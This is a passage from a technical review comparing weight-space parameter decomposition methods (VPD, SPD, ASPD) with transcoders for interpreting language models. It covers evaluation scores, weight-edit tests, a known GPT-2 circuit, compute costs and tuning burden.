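VPD does not directly control sparsity (L0), and the main VPD runs had no mechanism to hold L0 at 32. Cao and colleagues observed that the sparsity penalty was often too weak or too strong, which made components very dense or very sparse, so they added a controller to the runs with the local loss. After the first 10% of training, the controller raises the sparsity coefficient when L0 is too high and lowers it when L0 is too low. It leaves the coefficient unchanged when L0 is within about 15% of the target.

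They also trained ordinary VPD with the controller to check whether that would fix it. The intruder score fell from 0.37 to 0.34 on GPT-2 small and from 0.22 to 0.20 on Qwen, so an uncontrolled L0 doesn't explain the failure. A target of 32 may still be a poor choice for VPD, which used about 8.5 subcomponents per matrix in the 67-million-parameter model.

The controller also partly addresses the complaint about tuning, because it automatically adjusts the coefficient on the importance penalty. Bushnaq and colleagues call this coefficient one of the most sensitive settings and say that it often needs adjustment. The controller does not adjust the learning rate or the relative weights of the other losses. The listed loss coefficients for VPD are identical on all three models. By contrast, Vigouroux and Sharkey, who used a related method in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From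 Neural Networks*, changed even the schedule between decompositions, starting the adversarial loss after 80% of training in one and after 20% in another.

Other differences from the original VPD remain unchecked:

- VPD trained on one matrix at a time instead of on all matrices together.
- The importance network was smaller. On the two larger models it had five layers of width 1,024, compared with eight of width 2,048 in the VPD paper, for a similar number of subcomponents.
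- VPD trained on less than a sixth as many tokens as in the VPD paper.
- ASPD and PD Transcoder used a nested loss, which also requires the first sixteenth, eighth, quarter and half of the dictionary to reconstruct the target on their own. VPD had no counterpart to it.

Training on one matrix could matter most, because changing a single matrix in a 36-layer model may barely affect its predictions, whichever components the masks remove. VPD's ablation losses would then be small for both good and bad decompositions, and would give little guidance on how to split the matrix. Masking many matrices together does more damage and might give a clearer signal. The importance network would also receive the inputs of all these matrices, whereas in Cao and colleagues' single-matrix formulation it receives only that matrix's input.

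This is a conjecture, and whole-model training has its own problems, because the final loss is the training signal for every matrix at once. The training details describe a VPD importance network for all of GPT-2 small, but Cao and colleagues report no scores for such a run. Those scores would have been the best check on whether the single-matrix setting caused the failure.

As of early October 2026, the VPD researchers don't seem to have replied, and no independent replication seems to have appeared. Bushnaq and colleagues put the VPD paper on arXiv that month with its April text, which doesn't discuss ASPD.

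### Whether a component writes what it responds to

A component can fire in a clear context and write something unrelated to it. To test for this, Cao and colleagues trained a separate SAE on the output of each matrix and estimated which SAE latent each component affected most. They took the dot product of the component's write direction with the latent's encoder vector and multiplied it by the average size of the component's activation when that latent fires. The judge compared nine examples for the component with nine for the latent and scored the pair 3 if the meanings were similar, 2 if it was uncertain and 1 if they were different. The table gives the average score over 200 pairs minus the average for random pairs, so 0 is chance and 2 is the maximum.

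| Method | GPT-2 small | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASPD | 1.02 | 0.30 | 0.61 |
| PD Transcoder | 0.94 | 0.27 | 0.64 |
| VPD | 0.31 | −0.02 | 0.17 |
| VPD with local loss | 0.45 | 0.07 | 0.10 |

The intervals extend 0.10 to 0.17 on either side, which is too wide to distinguish ASPD from PD Transcoder. Tying components to the residual stream therefore made no measurable difference here, even on Gemma, where it doubled the intruder score.

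Using an SAE to judge the outputs favours PD Transcoder and ASPD over VPD. The SAE and PD Transcoder both learn a sparse code for $y_t$ with BatchTopK, an L0 of 32, the nested loss and a loss that revives dead latents. ASPD shares most of these ingredients. VPD learns components that matter to the model's predictions, and these may not line up with directions that are good for reconstructing $y_t$. ASPD has a further advantage on Qwen because its encoder reads the residual stream after the attention block, which already contains the output that its components have to reproduce. Cao and colleagues chose this position because the residual stream before the block doesn't contain the information that attention collects from other tokens.

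The test gives higher scores to components that copy or strengthen a meaning than to ones that transform it. A component that responds to "princess" and makes "her" more likely would get a low score if the judge considered the two contexts different, even though researchers want to find this kind of computation.

### Weight edits

If a component implements one function, removing it from the weights should affect that function and little else. Cao and colleagues used the same SAE to measure this. They picked one or more target latents, found the components with the largest estimated effect on each, and subtracted those components from the matrix. They then measured how much each latent's activation $f_i$ changed on tokens where at least one target was active:

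$$\text{localisation}=\frac{\sum_{j\in\text{targets}}\mathbb E\,|\Delta f_j|}{\sum_{\text{all }i}\mathbb E\,|\Delta f_i|}.$$

A score of 1 means that only the targets changed. Tests on a single target removed between 1 and 50 components and averaged the results. Tests on sets of up to 50 targets removed up to ten components per target, or up to 50 when the set had only one target. The table divides each score by the score for removing the same number of random components.

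| Method | One target: GPT-2 small | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen3 8B | Target sets: GPT-2 small | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASPD | 3.1 | 2.7 | 6.7 | 2.8 | 1.8 | 11.1 |
| PD Transcoder | 3.0 | 4.3 | 2.5 | 2.4 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| VPD | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| VPD with local loss | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

ASPD's higher ratios on Qwen come mostly from the low scores of its random edits. With one target, localisation was almost the same for ASPD (0.053) and PD Transcoder (0.050). Dividing these scores by the ratios suggests that edits to random components scored about 0.008 for ASPD and 0.020 for PD Transcoder.

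The edits were also imprecise in absolute terms. Even at a score of 0.053, about 95% of the total change was in latents other than the target. Many of these changes may be tiny, since the total covers tens of thousands of latents, but the score doesn't show how they are distributed.

VPD's scores below 1 mean that the selected subcomponents did worse than random ones. A plausible reason is that the subcomponents with the largest effect on any given latent were dense, affecting many latents. The ranking may also have missed relevant subcomponents, because it averages a component's signed activation over tokens. A VPD subcomponent that is strongly positive on half the tokens and strongly negative on the other half gets an average near zero. PD Transcoder's components don't have this problem because they fire only when their activation is positive.

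The test leaves out most of what VPD trains for. It counts only changes in the output of one matrix, so an edit that disturbs many latents without changing any prediction gets a low score. It also excludes tokens on which no target is active. VPD's ablation loss should help most on those tokens, and ASPD has no such loss. Its gate switches a component off on irrelevant tokens, but subtracting the component from the weights affects every token.

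Nobody has published a test of whether editing a model with ASPD or PD Transcoder changes its predictions on unrelated texts. The localisation scores are decent evidence that the methods' components can change a chosen direction in a matrix's output, but weak evidence that the edits leave the model's other behaviour intact.

### Adding VPD's losses to a transcoder

VPD differs from PD Transcoder in several ways, so Cao and colleagues also changed one loss at a time. They trained PD Transcoder with a penalty on any difference between $W$ and the sum of its components, and separately with an ablation loss that switched inactive components on at random. They also removed each of these losses from VPD. The table gives intruder scores without a cutoff.

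| Training | GPT-2 small | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| PD Transcoder | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| With the sum penalty | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| With the ablation loss | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| VPD with local loss | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Without the sum penalty | 0.42 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Without the ablation loss | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

The ablation loss reduced PD Transcoder to chance on GPT-2 small and nearly to chance on Qwen. It also lowered the match in meaning on all three models, including from 0.94 to 0.33 on GPT-2 small and from 0.64 to 0.12 on Qwen. These drops are the most direct evidence that VPD's requirements, not just its settings, can conflict with interpretable units.

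The result could mean that the ablation loss destroys good units by requiring an independence that the network's mechanisms don't have. It could also mean that PD Transcoder's units were clear because they were narrow slices of broader mechanisms, and the ablation loss is meant to prevent such slicing. Intruder scores can't distinguish these cases, but counting alive components at several dictionary sizes, as in the VPD paper, would help.

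The experiment also didn't fully reproduce VPD. It used random masks but no adversary, which Cao and colleagues say they couldn't add without changing the architecture. They never combined the ablation loss with the sum penalty, although VPD relies on both. They chose the ablation coefficient to keep the losses in proportion, with values ranging from 0.0011 on Gemma to 1.4 on Qwen, and list only one value per model.

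Removing the ablation loss from VPD lowered the intruder score on GPT-2 small from 0.43 to 0.28 but raised it slightly on Gemma and Qwen. Removing the loss also made single-target edits less precise on every model, with the ratio on Qwen falling from 1.1 to 0.4. The loss therefore seems to have helped VPD's edits, although it ruined PD Transcoder's on GPT-2 small and Qwen. Cao and colleagues still believe that the loss provides useful properties, including protection against feature splitting, and leave adapting it to ASPD for future work.

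### A known circuit in GPT-2 small

Cao and colleagues also trained ASPD on all 72 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 small together, with 6,144 components per matrix, and looked for a circuit that Kevin Wang and colleagues had mapped in 2022. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model predicts "Mary". Wang and colleagues traced this prediction to several groups of attention heads. Some detect that "John" occurs twice, others use this to steer attention away from "John", and a last group copies the remaining name.

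ASPD found components that fit this account. One in the output matrix of layer 3 responds to repeated names and tokens, and one in layer 5 responds to tokens that continue a repeated sequence. Each is among its matrix's four strongest contributors to components in the layer 8 head that steers attention away from "John". Tests on random token sequences whose second half repeated the first supported both descriptions. Deleting one query component and one key component of the layer 8 head from the weights greatly reduced the head's attention to the second "John".

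This is better evidence about mechanisms than the intruder scores, because it involves the weights directly and an outside account of what they do. But the researchers knew which heads to examine and what to expect, so it doesn't show that ASPD would reveal an unknown circuit. They report the deletion's effect on the attention pattern but not on the probability of "Mary".

The components were also less specific than the circuit requires. Cao and colleagues found none specific to "Mary", and in layer 5 they found one for tokens that follow a name but none for tokens that follow "John". Several other components seemed to respond to the same thing, and Cao and colleagues say this could be feature splitting. Query, key and value components with the same number in a layer always fire together because they share a gate to save computation, so their matching descriptions are not independent findings.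 Nobody has traced this circuit with VPD, although GPT-2 small is less than twice the size of the model already decomposed in full with that method.

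## What each method costs to train and tune

By a rough estimate, one VPD decomposition of the 67-million-parameter model took more than four times as much computation as training the model. A set of baseline transcoders took at most about 1% as much computation as the VPD run. These figures are estimates because Bushnaq and colleagues report tokens, batch sizes and network sizes, but not GPU hours.

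### Memory and passes per training step

Every APD component has as many parameters as the whole network. Braun and colleagues put the worst case at something like $O(N^2)$ for a network with $N$ parameters. For the 28 million weights that VPD decomposed, 10,000 APD components would take about 280 billion numbers, while VPD's 38,912 rank-one subcomponents take 121 million.

APD also needs many passes through the network at each training step. It runs the original network forward, then backward once per output to estimate how much each component matters. Another forward and backward pass trains the selected components. A toy network with 100 outputs therefore needs 100 backward passes per step for the estimates alone, and a language model with 50,277 possible next tokens would need 50,277. Braun and colleagues suggest that random sampling might reduce this to one.

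SPD avoids these backward passes by learning the importances. It runs the network once with random masks on all matrices, and once more for each matrix with masks on that matrix only. A network with 24 matrices would need 25 masked passes per step. VPD instead uses a single pass that masks a random number of matrices at each token position.

VPD then adds three masked passes for its adversary. The first two only make the masks more damaging, and the third also trains the subcomponents. The network that predicts causal importance also takes a lot of compute to train. Its published dimensions imply about 539 million parameters, eight times as many as the model it helps to explain.

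The adversary also uses about 15 gigabytes of memory at 32-bit precision. It keeps a separate mask setting for every subcomponent at each of the 32,768 token positions in a batch, about 1.3 billion numbers in all, and the Adam optimiser stores two running averages for each.

Training a layerwise PLT requires only the inputs and outputs of one MLP. Researchers can run the original model forward, save these activations and reuse them for dictionaries of different sizes, without running the model backward. Saving them for 500 million tokens would take about 1.5 terabytes per layer at 16-bit precision, so generating them in small batches may be more practical.

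A CLT needs the activations of all layers at once, and its size grows faster with depth than that of a set of PLTs. In a model with $L$ layers, a CLT has $L(L+1)/2$ decoder matrices and a set of PLTs has $L$. Counting encoders too, the CLT is 1.75 times as large as the PLTs in a four-layer model and almost ten times as large in a 36-layer model.

Training transcoders end to end takes more compute because gradients have to pass through the rest of the model. VPD also needs this extra compute, even on a single matrix, because every masked pass runs through all later layers. Cao and colleagues avoid this in ASPD by using a local loss.

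### A rough count for the 67-million-parameter model

*Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* estimates training computation by counting $2mn$ operations for multiplying one token's activations by an $m$ by $n$ matrix, and twice as many operations for a backward pass as for a forward pass. The estimate leaves out small operations such as normalisation.

Let $F_T$ be the cost of one forward pass through the original model, $F_\Gamma$ the cost for the importance network, and $F_D$ the cost for the decomposed model. With one random and three adversarial masked passes, VPD's cost per token is

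$$F_T+3F_\Gamma+3(1+3)F_D\approx 0.14+3.33+3.91\approx 7.4\ \text{billion operations}.$$

The table applies the same rule to the other training runs. It assumes dictionaries of exactly 4,096 and 32,768 latents per layer.

| Training run | Trained parameters | Tokens | Estimated operations per token | Estimated total operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 67 million | 52.4 billion | 0.42 billion | $2.2\times10^{19}$ |
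| VPD | 660 million | 13.1 billion | 7.4 billion | $9.7\times10^{19}$ |
| Four small PLTs, layerwise | 25 million | 0.5 billion | 0.21 billion | $1.1\times10^{17}$ |
| Four large PLTs, layerwise | 201 million | 0.5 billion | 1.3 billion | $6.4\times10^{17}$ |
| Four large PLTs, end to end | 201 million | 0.5 billion | 1.7 billion | $8.3\times10^{17}$ |
| Small CLT, layerwise | 44 million | 0.5 billion | 0.33 billion | $1.6\times10^{17}$ |
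| Large CLT, layerwise | 352 million | 0.5 billion | 2.2 billion | $1.1\times10^{18}$ |

On a GPU that sustains 200 trillion operations per second, the VPD run would take about 134 hours and the four large layerwise PLTs just under one hour. Actual running times could differ a lot, because the rule doesn't account for memory traffic or how efficiently each program uses the hardware. It also leaves out the remainders $\Delta^l$, which would add about a tenth to VPD's total.

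About 45% of VPD's computation goes to the importance network and 40% to the adversary, so a smaller importance network could save a lot of computation. Bushnaq and colleagues usually make it between half and twice as deep as the target model, and in the main run it was twice as deep. They haven't studied this choice closely.

Training VPD takes roughly 90 to 900 times as much computation as training the layerwise transcoders, mainly because VPD trained on 26 times as many tokens. Per token, it takes only 3 to 35 times as much, and it decomposes attention as well as the MLPs. Training the four large PLTs on as many tokens as VPD would have taken about 17% of the computation of one VPD run, so computation was no obstacle to a baseline with an equal number of tokens.

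Braun and colleagues argued in the APD paper that parameter decomposition might need less compute than sparse dictionaries. They wrote that a full account of a network would need a dictionary for every layer and a way of connecting the latents, and that nobody knows in advance how large the dictionaries should be. The estimates for this model suggest the opposite. All 16 layerwise runs in the main comparison, with two dictionary sizes and four sparsity levels for each type of transcoder, together took only about 8% of the compute of the VPD run. But these transcoders leave out attention, and the training estimates don't include the work of tracing circuits afterwards.

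A single VPD run gives several points on the curve of reconstruction against sparsity, because researchers can change the importance threshold after training. A transcoder trained with BatchTopK normally needs a new run for each sparsity level.

VPD's compute requirements on a large model are harder to estimate. VPD is estimated to use about 18 times as much compute per token as ordinary training. If that ratio held for a model with eight billion parameters, running VPD on 13 billion tokens would take as much compute as training the model on about 230 billion tokens. A larger model might also need more tokens, more adversarial steps or a larger importance network.

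### Tuning APD and SPD

APD often needed extensive tuning even on toy models, and the hardest setting to tune was $k$, the preset number of active components. Braun and colleagues had fewer problems on their larger toy models and hoped that APD's sensitivity to its settings would fade with scale, because there is less interference in higher dimensions. But APD had difficulties with more than two layers, and in the SPD paper Bushnaq and colleagues attribute these to the same sensitivity.

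SPD has five settings besides those of the optimiser: three loss coefficients, the exponent $p$ in the importance penalty, and the number of random masks per step (one is enough). Researchers also choose how many subcomponents to provide. Bushnaq and colleagues say that SPD needed less tuning than APD, but they support this with successful decompositions and don't count the settings they tried for each method. SPD decomposed networks that APD couldn't, which is good evidence of an improvement but doesn't measure how much tuning either method needed.

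*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* attributes part of SPD's improvement over APD to the gradients. APD updates only the $k$ selected components on each batch, so the reconstruction loss can't correct a component that APD wrongly leaves out. SPD's random masks leave even unimportant subcomponents partly on, so training can correct them.

The importance coefficient partly replaced $k$. In theory, any value above zero would be enough if batches had no noise, computers had unlimited precision, and inactive mechanisms had no effect on the output. But of the five values Bushnaq and colleagues showed for the one-layer residual MLP, only the middle one gave the expected decomposition. They still describe the coefficient as much more forgiving than $k$.

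Some of this sensitivity came from an implementation flaw. SPD's importance function could go slightly below zero, which let some masks become negative and made training unstable. VPD keeps importances at zero or above and changes only how the gradient passes through that limit. Bushnaq and colleagues report in the VPD paper that this change largely removes the false splitting they had seen when the coefficient was too high.

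### The training recipe for VPD

VPD has more settings than SPD. Bushnaq and colleagues keep several fixed, including the two reconstruction coefficients and the schedule for $p$. They list six that usually need adjusting for a new model, and the first three in the table typically take the most work.

| Setting | Value in the main run | Advice and known problems |
|---|---|---|
| Importance coefficient | $2\times10^{-4}$ | If it is too high, the decomposition collapses and reconstructs poorly. If it is too low, too many subcomponents are active at once. |
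| Learning rate | $5\times10^{-5}$, falling to a tenth of that | No general value given. |
| Adversary's learning rate | 0.01 | Depends on the main learning rate. |
| Frequency coefficient | $1\times10^{-4}$ | Start at half the importance coefficient. Raising it also increases sparsity, so the importance coefficient may have to come down. |
| Number of subcomponents | 38,912 | Provide more than the model needs, ideally no more than about twice as many. |
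| Penalty on the remainders | $10^7$ | Raise it tenfold at a time until the subcomponents alone reproduce the model. A far higher value can hurt training. |

The main run had 3.9 times as many subcomponents as were alive at the end, and more than 11 times as many in the second layer, contrary to the advice on how many to use. The capacity experiment suggests that this did little harm, but the unused subcomponents still added compute to every masked pass.

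Tuning is slow partly because the final sparsity appears late in training. The average number of active subcomponents starts high and keeps dropping as $p$ falls over the run. Bushnaq and colleagues recommend watching the importance penalty early in training, because it predicts the final L0 better than the current L0 does. With BatchTopK, researchers set the average L0 of a transcoder in advance.

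The most important check on a finished run is the loss under a new adversary. For this test, Bushnaq and colleagues keep the adversary's learning rate times the number of steps at about 2, with a rate of 0.1 for 20 steps. Deeper models may need more steps.

### How many settings each side tried

The VPD paper doesn't report how many settings were tried, so readers can't tell how much tuning the method took. According to its contribution statement, two of the researchers tuned various methods throughout the project. Others worked on the adversary's settings, and the team tried at least three earlier designs for the importance network. Some of the early tuning was done on toy models and a small model trained on simple stories. The additional VPD runs listed in the paper vary the random seed, the capacity or the choice of losses, but not the learning rate or the penalty coefficients.

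The transcoder runs included 16 layerwise runs, at least 30 end-to-end runs, and 20 runs to compare random seeds, some of which may already be counted in the other groups. The runs differed in dictionary size, sparsity level and training objective, but all used a learning rate of $3\times10^{-4}$. The paper doesn't report whether Bussmann had compared other values first.

VPD therefore had more tuning than the transcoders, even though there were more transcoder runs. Those runs provide the points for a plot, while VPD's settings came from a long search on several models. Transcoders probably need less tuning, since BatchTopK has no sparsity coefficient and other researchers had already found reasonable defaults. But a learning rate that suits a small layerwise PLT may not suit a large CLT trained end to end. Testing three or four learning rates for each type would have taken little compute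 compared with one VPD run.

The transcoders' listed batch size is 4,096, presumably in tokens, which gives about 122,000 training steps. If the unit were 512-token sequences, there would have been only 238 steps, far too few for a fair baseline.

VPD's poor results on the three larger models are also harder to interpret because VPD relies on tuning, and Cao and colleagues mostly kept its loss coefficients fixed for those models.

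### Cheaper variants

Researchers who care about only one kind of input can avoid decomposing the whole model. Vigouroux and Sharkey train on two streams, one of target inputs and one of ordinary text. The subcomponents must explain the target inputs sparsely, and everything else can stay in the remainder, which is always fully on for ordinary text.

On the one-layer residual MLP, a decomposition of three inputs converged in about 500 steps, compared with about 2,500 for all 100. The full decomposition needs at least 100 subcomponents per matrix, while as few as five were enough for the three inputs.

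Vigouroux and Sharkey also applied the method to the 67-million-parameter model, targeting code in CSS, the language used to style web pages. They estimate that this took about 7% of the computation of the full VPD run. Applying their rule to the listed settings gives 5.5% to 7%, depending on whether the adversarial passes also run on ordinary text. The run needed less computation because it used an eighth as many steps, about a sixth as many subcomponents, and an importance network roughly a tenth the size.

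The targeted run produced 1,638 subcomponents, with an average of 89.6 active per token, and had an adversarial KL divergence of 0.45. Vigouroux and Sharkey write that its reconstruction accuracy matches and exceeds that of the full decomposition. This comparison favours the targeted run because CSS is far more repetitive than the mixed text Bushnaq and colleagues used to evaluate VPD.

The decomposition that needs less compute can also be coarser. When the target consisted of two short Python prompts, the method found 77 subcomponents, although the same prompts activate 1,708 in the full decomposition. Two mechanisms that always work together on the target inputs can end up in one subcomponent. Early evidence also suggests that the CSS decomposition left some backup mechanisms in the remainder, which would be a problem for anyone trying to erase a skill completely.

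Dropping the ordinary text would save more computation, and Christensen and Riggs ran SPD on isolated prompts in 2025. Vigouroux and Sharkey tested this on a 12-layer model. The subcomponents reproduced the model's answers on the two Python prompts, but removing them badly disturbed its predictions on other text. When Vigouroux and Sharkey used both the prompts and ordinary text, they could erase either answer with almost no effect elsewhere.

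Sparse dictionaries can also be trained on narrow data. Researchers have trained SAEs on single domains such as clinical text, though to get better latents there, not to save computation. A PLT trained only on CSS would be a natural baseline for the 7% figure, and it would probably take much less computation still.

*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) describes a method that needs even less data. It splits weight matrices into units with sparse read and write connections, and one variant uses only the weights and no text. On GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3.5-27B, the paper reports a better tradeoff between circuit cost and quality than learned sparse replacements achieve at the same fidelity. The method's units don't have to pass VPD's test that unneeded parts can be removed in any combination, so its lower data requirement doesn't show that VPD's goal can be reached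 with less data.
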